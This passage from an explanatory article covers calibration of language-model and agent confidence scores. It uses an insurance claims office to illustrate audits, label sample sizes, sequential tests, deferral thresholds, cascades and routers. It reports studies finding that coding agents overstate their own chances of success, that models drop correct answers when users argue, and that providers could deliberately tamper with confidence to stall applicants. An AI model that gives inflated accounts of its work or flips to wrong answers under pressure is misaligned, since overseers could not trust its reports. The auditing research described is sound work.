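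On general reasoning, the preparation step without RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The confidence scores became less useful for deciding which answers to check, even though they matched accuracy more closely on average.

### When the user argues back

All these tests score the model's first answer. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues followed each first answer with a message, picked at random from a prepared set, to persuade the model to change its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, calibration error rose from 0.06 on the first answer to 0.26 on the second when confidence was measured from token probabilities, and from 0.22 to 0.42 when the model stated its confidence.

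Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the model's confidence often rose when they did. Among conversations in which the model became more confident, an average of 23.7% had gone from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The probe's errors were much lower, at 0.05 and 0.02 on the two turns, but Zhang and colleagues had trained it for exactly this kind of conversation. Larger and more recent models may be harder to persuade. Still, if the claims office lets customers discuss a decision with its assistant, it can't assume that a calibration test on first answers also applies to the assistant's answers after an argument.

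### Hedging and internal confidence

A reader may also judge a model's confidence from its tone. Reasoning models write things like "wait, let me check that again", which looks like doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such language matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models and five datasets of mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning problems.

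Researchers had one language model rate how decisive each step of another model's reasoning sounded. They then compared the ratings with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence: one from activations, one from token probabilities and one from resampling. For the resampling estimate, they regenerated a step ten times from the text before it and counted how often the new version agreed with the original. They did this for up to 20 steps per answer, so a single answer could require 200 continuations.

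The estimates of internal confidence disagreed badly. Across whole answers, decisive language had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated by resampling. "Internal confidence" therefore has no settled meaning unless someone specifies how it was measured.

Training a model to reason can make it sound less decisive without lowering these internal estimates. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence based on token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompting models to express their uncertainty more faithfully made almost no difference. Staff at the claims office would therefore be unwise to treat a hesitant explanation as a sign of a low confidence score.

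Confidence measured from a model's activations can also be badly wrong. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered only 11% of one set of expert-level questions correctly, yet its activation-based confidence averaged 0.82. The gap isn't strictly a calibration error, because 0.82 is an average over reasoning steps, not a probability that the final answer is right. It still suggests that access to a model's internals can't replace labels.

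### Declining to answer

Abstention works as a confidence score with only two values, because the model either answers or responds that it is unsure. Developers report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's behaviour and risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower.

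A model that often abstains can still be unreliable when it does answer. On a multilingual test of factual questions, the earlier Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of its system card. Even if the other 32.7% of responses were all correct, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it answered, though the digest presents these results as good calibration.

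### Agents predicting their own success

An agent that searches, edits files and runs tools can fail in many more ways than a model answering one question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code.

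| Model | Predicted success, after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not make agents better at telling successes from failures. It may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewing agent and distracts it from how hard the task was. In one case, the agent correctly identified the main risk before the work and predicted a 45% chance of success, then raised this to 82% after seeing code that turned out to fail. GPT's and Claude's estimates tended to drop during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

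Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it added no information about which code would fail. Adjusting the original estimates with a curve fitted to known outcomes reduced the error to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for the bad code, as a useful review should, although that difference could be due to chance.

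Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, likewise found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, although most predicted it better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, so their bad decisions came from errors in those estimates.

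Li and colleagues got a much better result from research agents in August 2026. The confidence that agents stated at the end of a task had an average AUROC of 0.85. These agents had to find obscure facts on the web and could check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, whereas the reviewers in the programming study could read the code but not run it. This may explain much of the difference. If so, an agent's confidence is more useful where the agent can check its own work.

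Even for the research agents, the measures gave a useful signal only late in a task. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five measures didn't help. Li and colleagues attribute the late signal largely to agents changing direction. On one English-language benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

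Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish, then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening partway. An agent's earlier confidence can reflect searches that it later abandons. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began with 70% confidence, searching for headmasters who became ambassadors. Its confidence fell to 55% as it tried other searches, then rose to 95% after it found and confirmed the right man.

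### One score for many steps

Suppose the claims office replaces its model with an agent that handles each claim in ten steps, such as finding the policy, reading the invoice and checking the date of the damage. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and later steps don't correct earlier ones, then the agent gets the whole claim right 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With fifty steps, it would be 36%. A confidence score of 0.98 could therefore be perfectly calibrated for each step but much too high as the probability that the whole claim is right.

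Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they fix some mistakes and build on others, but task length still matters a great deal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. As the tasks got longer, the success rate of a small GPT-5 model fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%. Stronger models now exist, but the problem for calibration is general. A constant confidence of 90% would be about right on the shortest tasks and too high by more than 80 points on the longest.

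It is also hard to tell what an agent is detecting when it scores well. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The reward was based on comparing that estimate with the final outcome. On recorded attempts at two text-based games and a simulated shopping site, AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. When the agent trained by acting in one of the games, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

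Hathidara then checked how much of the AUROC came from the step number and the length of the agent's output. A formula using only these two factors scored between 0.79 and 0.86, better than the trained agent in both games. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number suggests failure. With the two factors removed, the trained agent's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 and 0.68 in the games and 0.81 on the shopping site.

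Task difficulty can also inflate the figure. If an agent gives easy tasks a confidence of 0.9 and hard tasks 0.3, its scores will look good across a mixed set, even if they can't distinguish a successful attempt at a hard task from a failed one. Hathidara separated the two abilities by comparing several attempts at the same task. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at identifying which attempt at a given task would succeed. An agent like that could help the claims office pick out difficult claims before work starts. But if it attempted the same difficult claim twice and reached different decisions, its confidence would be a poor guide to which one to trust.

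## How an uncertainty audit is done

Published tests can't settle whether the claims office's scores are accurate, since a model may be well calibrated on trivia and overconfident about insurance. Someone has to test the scores on the office's own cases. Five things define such an audit:

- the claim tested, for example that 98% of the decisions scored 0.98 are right
- the cases sampled
- where the labels come from
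- what access the auditor has to the system
- whether the auditor may report the result without the provider's permission

A developer can run the same calculation on its own model and publish a calibration report, but it then chooses the cases and the measure, and can withhold a bad result. Srivastava and Sah don't count self-attested evidence as verifiable, because they require that an independent party be able to inspect the inputs and reproduce the analysis. An auditor's freedom to publish also matters statistically, because if a provider commissions five audits and releases only the best one, the published result partly reflects luck.

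An accuracy benchmark measures how often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly, and usually ignores its stated confidence. It may also test a different system from the one in use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices. The vendor's claims were about a private version specialised for particular tasks, but outside developers could ship only the general base model. The base model's self-reported confidence was saturated, so it gave little help in spotting wrong answers. The paper recommends auditing the version that developers can deploy.

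Auditors differ in how much of a system they can see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the usual arrangements, in which a company's own teams can inspect the model and its training data, third-party auditors and regulators typically see part of this, and outside researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor can test calibration from inputs and outputs alone if the outputs include confidence scores and the auditor can obtain labels.

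### The claim and the tolerance

Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same data by testing different claims. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, so a given score meant the same risk regardless of race. Researchers later tested both claims with an auditing tool and found that each was correct under its own definition of fairness.

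The auditor should therefore write down the claim and the tolerance before seeing any labels. For the claims office, the claim could be that in each confidence band, the share of correct decisions is within two percentage points of the stated confidence. The auditor should also list in advance the groups to check separately. If an auditor tests 20 groups at 95% confidence and all 20 are within the tolerance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to fail.

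### Choosing and labelling the cases

A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 600 from the office's top band and only 100 from the lowest. Sampling each band separately lets the auditor decide how many claims to label in each.

In *The Verification Tax*, a single-author mathematical preprint, Wang (2026) calculates that checking a group of customers that makes up 5% of cases takes 20 times as many labels as checking the whole population. In his example, a regulator needs 1.25 million labels to check ten groups to within two percentage points. Both figures assume random sampling from the whole population. If the auditor can tell who belongs to each group before labelling and samples within the groups, the same formula gives 62,500 labels.

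The people who label the claims should not see the model's score or decision. Someone who knows that the model rated a claim 98% likely to be invalid may not look as hard for reasons to pay it.

Even careful labellers make mistakes, and these distort the results most where the model makes few errors. If labellers get 2% of claims wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 3% will appear to have a 4.9% error rate, and the top band will appear to miss a two-point tolerance that it actually meets. It is probably worth paying two people to label each claim in that band and a third to settle disagreements.

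The auditor must also avoid counting related cases as separate evidence. If the model misreads a clause about storm damage, its decisions on 200 claims from one storm may all contain the same error. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in language models, where ten answers to one prompt often share a mistake. Its audit uses the prompt, rather than the answer, as the sampling unit.

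### How many labels it takes

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled cases. In the top band, where the error rate is 3%, a margin of half a percentage point takes about 4,470 labels, or three-quarters of a month's claims in that band. A margin of one point takes about 1,120.

The smaller sample would put accuracy between 96% and 98%. That is enough for the two-point tolerance, but it can't show that the model's score of 98% is too high. The larger sample would narrow the range to between 96.5% and 97.5%, which rules out 98%.

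Suppose the auditor labels 1,120 claims from the top band and 500 from each of the others, and the samples match the true rates.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Share right, 95% interval | Within two points of stated confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,120 | 96.0% to 98.0% | Yes, barely |
| 0.90 | 500 | 78.6% to 85.4% | No |
| 0.65 | 500 | 55.7% to 64.3% | Undecided |

A single figure for the whole system would hide these differences. The audit needs about 1,020 labels to reach a conclusion about the lowest band, slightly more than a month's supply.

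The middle band fails because of its water damage claims, which the auditor would discover by splitting the band by claim type. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to suspect could use Dey and colleagues' test, which looks for features of a case that predict leftover errors. The test can find only patterns that the auditor's chosen features can express.

The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. An auditor who labels 30 claims from the top band has a 40% chance of finding no errors, and the formula then gives an error rate of zero with zero margin of error. An exact calculation shows that 30 claims without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Wang proves that when a sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error, no method can reliably detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself.

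The claim that better models are harder to audit is true only for relative precision, where the margin of error is a fixed fraction of the error rate. Estimating an 18% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 22,700 labels, compared with 4,470 for a 3% rate. But half a point is a sixth of 3%, and the equivalent margin for 18% is three points, which takes only 630 labels. The office therefore needs more labels to detect a doubling of the error rate as errors become rarer.

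Continuous scores make the job harder still, because the auditor has to estimate a whole curve of accuracy against confidence. With m labels, an error rate ε and a limit L on how steeply the calibration gap can change between nearby scores, Wang shows that the best achievable error shrinks roughly like

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Halving the uncertainty therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a plain error rate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, he puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. The calibration figure is rough because the formula gives the rate of improvement but not its exact size. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to label as results come in, the factor falls to four. With 2,000 labels chosen this way, the estimates for three models were off by 0.008 to 0.009.

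The auditor should publish the test conditions along with the results. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes certificates that include a compliance score, its uncertainty and how the testers obtained it, including the disturbances they used to test robustness.

### When labels are late or missing

Labels for insurance claims can take months to arrive because customers appeal and investigators are slow. Some never arrive, and if only deferred claims get a human answer, routing can affect which labels do. An auditor can still learn something before the labels arrive, but every method for doing so relies on an assumption.

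A test for distribution shift compares new cases with old ones and needs no labels. Suppose the office expects 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 claims in the three bands, but one month the counts are 5,700, 3,200 and 1,100. A chi-squared test gives 38, and chance alone would produce a value above 14 less than once in a thousand months. The shift is real, but if each band is as accurate as before, it lowers overall accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

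Shift tests can also miss important changes. If a court rules that policies must cover a kind of damage that the office used to refuse, the claims look the same but the right answers change. The test helps only if a loss of accuracy comes with a visible change in the cases.

Other methods estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled cases. Dey and colleagues cite two, difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC). In its simplest form, DoC assumes that accuracy changes by as much as average confidence. In the month just described, average confidence falls by half a percentage point, so DoC estimates accuracy at 88.3%, close to the true 88.1%. ATC uses old labelled cases to find a cut-off. If 90% of the old answers were right and 90% of all the old answers scored above 0.70, ATC uses the share of new answers scoring above 0.70 as its estimate of the new accuracy.

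Both methods assume that a given score corresponds to the same accuracy as before. Suppose a new type of claim enters the top band and the model is right on only 80% of the claims in that band. If the number of claims in each band stays the same, neither estimate changes, but true overall accuracy drops to 78.6%.

Dey and colleagues also correct scores without new labels. They train a probe on old labelled answers to predict which new answers are right, then adjust the scores to match its predictions. This works if the probe's mistakes average out at each score, even if it often misjudges individual answers. Unlabelled data can't confirm that they do. Comparing the corrected scores with the probe's predictions doesn't help, because the scores were adjusted to match those predictions, whether or not they were accurate. The researchers therefore still use labels to decide whether to adopt a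 correction.

Wang proves that this problem affects any method that estimates calibration error without labels. Two offices can have identical claims, decisions and scores even though only one office's scores are calibrated. Without labels, their data are the same, so any method must give both the same estimate. For at least one office, that estimate will be wrong by at least half the difference between their calibration errors. Wang applies the argument to language models used as judges without access to the true answers. This is a worst-case result, and a judge that knows insurance law well might mark most claims correctly, but the office would need labels to find out.

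If labels arrive gradually, the auditor will want to check the results along the way. Ordinary 95% tests aren't valid for repeated checks, because checking accumulating data at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests solve this problem, and one way to build them is to bet against the claim. To test whether the top band's error rate is at most 2%, the auditor could proceed as follows:

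1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. For each new label, multiply the stake by 1.5 if the model was wrong and by 0.97/0.98 if it was right.
3. Reject the claim if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks. With the office's actual rate of 3%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 1,400 labels on average. A similar bet against the middle band's stated 90% takes only about 110 labels.

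The guarantee holds only if each new label comes from a fair sample. If the first labels come from customers who complained, they will contain too many wrongful refusals, and the stake will grow even if the claim is true.

Betting can also use labels efficiently when the sample size is fixed. Dey and colleagues used it to decide whether a corrected score was better than the original. Across 47,400 replays, they adopted a correction that also did better on held-out data 43% of the time with betting, compared with 15% with a more conventional bound.

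Vadlamani and colleagues want audits in general to become continuous in this way. They treat a fairness or safety requirement as a constraint, and the auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating it. When the risk passes a limit, someone intervenes. They suggest sequential tests as a basis for this. But theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that few people have defined safety precisely enough to monitor it. Continuous monitoring would also still need labels or one of the assumptions above.

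### Providers with a reason to misstate confidence

The scoring errors discussed so far have been accidental, but a vendor paid for each claim its model decides would benefit from scores that are too high. A provider may also benefit from scores that are too low. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confidential Guardian* that an institution could deliberately make its model appear unsure about people it doesn't want to serve, so that they face slow reviews instead of an open refusal. A lender could discourage applicants this way while reporting few rejections and appearing responsibly cautious.

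Testing accuracy does not reveal tampering with a model's confidence. In one experiment, tampering with a model that predicts loan repayment left its accuracy at about 92% but raised its overall calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029. The error in the affected confidence band reached 0.11.

A calibration test can catch such tampering, but a provider may refuse to show an auditor its model, and an auditor who sees only scores can't be sure that they came from it. Rabanser and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works in four steps:

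1. The provider commits to a model, which fixes it without showing it to the auditor.
2. For each case in a labelled reference set, the provider proves that the confidence score came from running that model.
3. The proof sorts the cases into confidence bands and adds up the confidence and accuracy in each.
4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every band is below a public tolerance.

It is important to check calibration error in every band as well as overall. The researchers suggest a realistic tolerance for overall calibration error might be 0.01 to 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.03, the tampered loan model would have passed on its overall error of 0.029 but failed on its error of 0.11 in the affected band.

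The time the proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. For the small loan model, it took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or about an hour for the 9,000 cases in the reference set. For a model that guesses age from photographs, the estimated time was 333 seconds per case, or 18 days for 4,741 photographs. Large language models are far bigger than either.

The proof's reliability also depends on the reference set. As the researchers removed the affected people from it, the tampering became harder to detect, and once all of them were gone the model looked only slightly underconfident. An auditor can make cheating harder by collecting a fresh set, but this costs more than using one supplied by the provider. Using the provider's set requires the auditor to trust that it represents the people the model will judge. A failed test doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated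 by accident.

### The auditor's own uncertainty

An audit can also leave some types of claim unchecked. *The Alignment Flywheel* treats a lack of past checks as a reason to defer, and measures that lack with a separate number called audit coverage uncertainty.

The design's medical demonstrations use a crude version, a lookup table that gives coverage uncertainty of 0.15 to 0.20 for a registered type of case and 0.85 to 0.90 for any other. In one demonstration with 15 invented cases, the system escalated nine at first and none after two updates. Three of the nine became automatic approvals once the table listed their types as covered. Unlike an interval for the error rate, such a table can't distinguish a type that someone checked once from one checked a thousand times. With 30 error-free labels, the interval extends to almost 10%, while with 300 it extends to about 1%.

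Srivastava and Sah apply the same thinking to whether to use a system at all. They treat confidence as a property of the evidence available to the decision-maker, not of the system. An organisation should act only if its confidence that the evidence warrants the decision reaches a threshold set in advance, and the threshold should be higher where safety is at stake. This is why only one of their two hospitals could defend using the model.

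The idea is hard to put into practice. Srivastava and Sah give no formula for this confidence and instead list several existing methods an organisation could use. They also want the confidence to be calibrated, but checking calibration takes many similar decisions, and an insurer may decide only once whether to deploy a model.

An audit loses its value over time, even if the office using the system changes nothing, because customers adapt, developers retrain models, and the cases change. One recommendation is to time new audits by how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Wang's rule is to divide the tolerance by the rate at which calibration error grows. If the office tolerates two percentage points and the error grows by half a point a month, an audit stays valid for four months. The office needs at least two audits to estimate that growth rate.

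## When to act and when to pass a case to another model

An audit can show how often the model is right at each score, but whether 82% is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs the claims office $100 on average and a human review costs $12. Assume for now that reviewers are always right.

If the model has probability p of being right about a claim, letting it decide costs (1 − p)E on average, where E is the cost of an error. A review costs R whatever p is. The model should therefore decide when

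(1 − p)E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R/E

This is Chow's rule from 1970, with the penalty λ written as R/E. For the claims office, the threshold is 1 − 12/100 = 0.88.

The rule depends on the true probability, but the office has only a score. The middle band's stated score of 0.90 clears the threshold, so an office that trusts its scores will automate these 3,000 claims. Their true probability is 0.82, so they should go to reviewers. Automating them produces 540 errors, which cost $54,000 a month, while reviewing them all would cost $36,000. The mistake costs $18,000 a month, but the office would believe it was saving $6,000 because the scores imply only 300 errors.

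Miscalibration is expensive here because it moves the middle band across the threshold. The lowest band's score is also too high, but this costs nothing because 0.65 and 0.60 are both far below 0.88. If a review cost $20, the threshold would be 0.80 and the middle band's overconfidence would be harmless too. The scores lead to the wrong decision about the middle band only if a review costs between $10 and $18, so the office can use a rough estimate of its costs unless the review cost is near one of those limits.

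The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If a wrongful refusal costs $200 and a wrongful payment costs $50, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.94 for refusing a claim and 0.76 for paying it.

The office can also treat claims within the same band differently. In the middle band, the model is right on 91% of the 2,000 car claims, so automating those and reviewing only the water damage claims would cost $30,000, which is $6,000 less than reviewing the whole band.

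### Risk against automated share

Lowering the threshold lets the system decide more cases but usually increases selective risk, the error rate among the cases it decides. A plot of selective risk against automated share shows this trade-off. The office's three scores give three points on the curve, and the table adds the monthly cost of errors and reviews.

| Claims the system decides | Automated share | Errors | Selective risk | Monthly cost |
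|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | n/a | $120,000 |
| Top band | 60% | 180 | 3.0% | $66,000 |
| Top and middle bands | 90% | 720 | 8.0% | $84,000 |
| All | 100% | 1,120 | 11.2% | $112,000 |

With both upper bands automated, the office gets 720 errors, although the stated scores imply 420, or a selective risk of 4.7%.

The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, and better discrimination gives a better curve. If the scores were random, selective risk would be 11.2% at every share. If they ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, selective risk would stay at zero until the system was deciding 88.8% of claims. The office also needs good calibration for its threshold of 0.88 to select the right point on the curve. Alternatively, the office could find that point by labelling a sample at each score and working out the costs, and then the scores wouldn't need to be calibrated.

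### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold chosen from a small labelled sample may look safer than it is. Conformal risk control, the extension of conformal prediction mentioned earlier, allows for this. Suppose the office wants the system to decide at most 3% of all incoming claims wrongly:

1. Label 999 past claims, drawn at random.
2. For each possible threshold, count the claims that the system would have decided itself and got wrong.
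3. Add 1 to the count and divide by 1,000.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is 3% or less.

In a typical sample, automating only the top band would let through 18 errors (1.9%), while automating the middle band as well would let through 72 (7.3%). The procedure therefore sets the threshold at 0.98.

The extra 1 counts the new claim as an error, because the office doesn't know the right answer for it. If the office did know, it could choose the threshold using all 1,000 claims, including the new one. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the system decides the new claim wrongly would be at most 3%. Counting the new claim as an error can only make the threshold stricter.

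The guarantee limits wrong decisions to 3% of all claims, including those the system passes on. If the system decides 60% of claims, up to 5% of its decisions could be wrong. The argument also requires that the number of errors not rise as the threshold goes up. Selective risk, the error rate among the claims the system decides, can rise, because a higher threshold removes correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

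To limit selective risk itself, the office can fix a threshold and then test it. If it labels 500 random claims from the top band and finds 15 errors, it can be 95% confident that the band's error rate is below about 4.6%. An office that wants to try several thresholds should start with the strictest and stop at the first one that fails. Otherwise it may pick a threshold that passed by luck.

Both methods assume that new claims come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose a storm brings in 2,000 extra water damage claims, all scored 0.98, and the model gets 85% of them right. The system now makes 480 errors on 12,000 claims, or 4%, at the same threshold. A new version of the model can also break the guarantee, since its score of 0.98 may correspond to a different accuracy.

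Once the system decides every claim in the top band, the office also stops getting labels from reviewers and can no longer tell how accurate the band is. It can avoid this by sending reviewers a random sample of the automated claims. Reviewing a hundred a month would cost $1,200, which seems cheap next to the $18,000 that one wrongly automated band was costing.

### Learning to defer

A developer can train a model with deferral as one of its possible answers, instead of applying a threshold to a yes-or-no model. Chandrasekaran took this approach with EvaluatorDPT, the model described earlier that answers YES, NO or TBD. It is a version of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and processes at most 128 tokens at a time.

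The training labels come mostly from public collections of sentence pairs. The label is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts the second, and TBD if it leaves the matter open. For example, if the first sentence says that a manager approved one new project and the second says that the manager approved all of them, the label is TBD.

TBD therefore describes the evidence, while Chow's rule is about how likely the model is to be wrong. A model may be highly confident, and right, that a claim file lacks a plumber's report, or it may misread a complete file. A TBD answer means the office needs to ask for the report, while a low confidence score means someone else should read the file. An office would probably want both signals.

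EvaluatorDPT's weakness on TBD matters most for routing. Of the 14,064 test items that it should have deferred, it answered YES or NO on 2,872 (about 20%). It also deferred 2,878 items that it should have answered. Chandrasekaran considers a missed deferral worse because it turns an unclear case into an action, while an unnecessary deferral usually only triggers a review.

A threshold still helps a model that has learned to defer. When Chandrasekaran withheld the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence, the average F1 across the three classes rose from 0.825 to 0.863 on the remaining cases. Using entropy or the margin between the top two answers to measure doubt worked equally well. Operators can set a separate threshold for each answer, as the office would need to do if the threshold were 0.94 for refusals and 0.76 for payments.

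The evidence that learned deferral beats a threshold is weak, though. Average F1 fell to 0.49 when the TBD answer was removed, but this was almost inevitable, because TBD is the correct answer for nearly a third of the test items and a model that can only answer YES or NO gets all of those wrong. A fairer comparison would train a separate yes-or-no model and tune its threshold. Chandrasekaran, of the company Simple Machine Mind, leaves this to future work.

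### Cascades and routers

A deferred case can also go to a stronger model. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the case moves to a more expensive model if that answer looks doubtful. A router chooses one model before any has answered.

A cascade has more information, because it can use the cheap model's answer and its confidence. However, it pays for two answers whenever it escalates, and the customer waits for both. If the cheap model costs c per case, the expensive one costs C, and a share s of cases escalates, the average cost is c + sC. This is less than always using the expensive model only if

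s < 1 − c/C

If the cheap model in a cascade costs a twentieth as much as the expensive one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of cases. That limit falls to 50% if the cheap model costs half as much.

Low confidence alone is not a good enough reason to escalate to another model, because the stronger model may find the same cases hard. Escalation pays when

E(p₂ − p₁) > C

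where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of being right. Suppose a stronger model costs the office $2 a claim and gets 92% of the middle band right, but only 61% of the lowest band. In the middle band it avoids $10 of errors per claim for $2, and the total of $10 per claim for the model and its remaining errors is less than the $12 for a human review. In the lowest band it avoids only $1 of errors for the same $2. Those claims should go straight to a person, even though they are the ones about which the first model has most doubt.

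Routing can also depend on risk, topic or cost instead of confidence. The office might send every claim above $20,000 to a person, water damage claims to a specialist model, and everything else to a cheaper model once it has spent its monthly budget. Unlike a confidence threshold, a rule based on the amount claimed still works when the model is confidently wrong. People who write the inputs can manipulate routers, for example by wording a request so that it goes to the model they prefer.

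### How much routers gain

Any router should be compared with the simple option of using the best single model for everything. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using 21 datasets and 33 models. The routers it tests include two well-known early designs: FrugalGPT, a cascade that runs models from small to large, and RouteLLM, which is trained on data about which answers people prefer.

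In the benchmark's cost-aware tests, routers chose among 13 leading models of 2025, and the best single model was GPT-5. At best, routing either beat GPT-5's average accuracy by 4% or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. The 4% is relative, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to 62.4%.

Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. FrugalGPT and another early design, HybridLLM, had difficulty saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms. It chose from its own pool of models, which users can't change, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like.

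Avengers-Pro, the winner on cost, simply groups similar questions and picks a model for each group. Li and colleagues also found that, when choosing among smaller models, the leading routers did about as well as a hypothetical router that always used the best model for each question's dataset. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling mathematics from programming. An insurer might get much of the same benefit from a written rule that sends car claims to one model and water damage claims to another, and such a rule is much easier to audit.

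*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and also found little difference between them. On average, the five best methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other. One of these five was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) had already reported that this method matches or beats more complex routers. It also needs little computation, since indexing a million past questions would take an estimated five minutes on one processor core.

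Even the best router configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, depending on the benchmark. The oracle is an imaginary router that picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. No real router could close the whole gap, because the oracle gets credit even when a model is right by luck. But luck doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, since about 93% of it remained when Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on one benchmark and took the majority result.

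Much of the gap comes from questions that few models can answer. These made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Routers tended to send these questions to the strongest model overall, even though the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool. Li and colleagues likewise found that two leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of the study's 20 smaller models answered correctly.

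Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger model to represent the questions, and trained the whole router from end to end. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average, leaving the routers 13 points below the oracle. The researchers suspect that a question by itself doesn't contain enough information. They suggest giving routers part of a model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt, which would make routers more like cascades.

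Routing by confidence works only if a model's confidence falls when it can't solve a problem. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a small reasoning model that had already undergone confidence training was 39.1% less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A cascade using those confidence scores would escalate too few of the harder problems. Wang and colleagues say that adding their preparation step before confidence training improves routing.

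Both routing studies trained and tested routers on splits of the same benchmarks, so their results are probably close to a best case. A router at the claims office would receive new kinds of claims, and providers would update the models behind it. After an update, the router's record of which model is good at what would be out of date. To correct that record, the office would have to run the new version on a set of labelled claims.

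### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The listed signals describe the request and don't include confidence in an answer. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Once users reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over, which is routing by cost.

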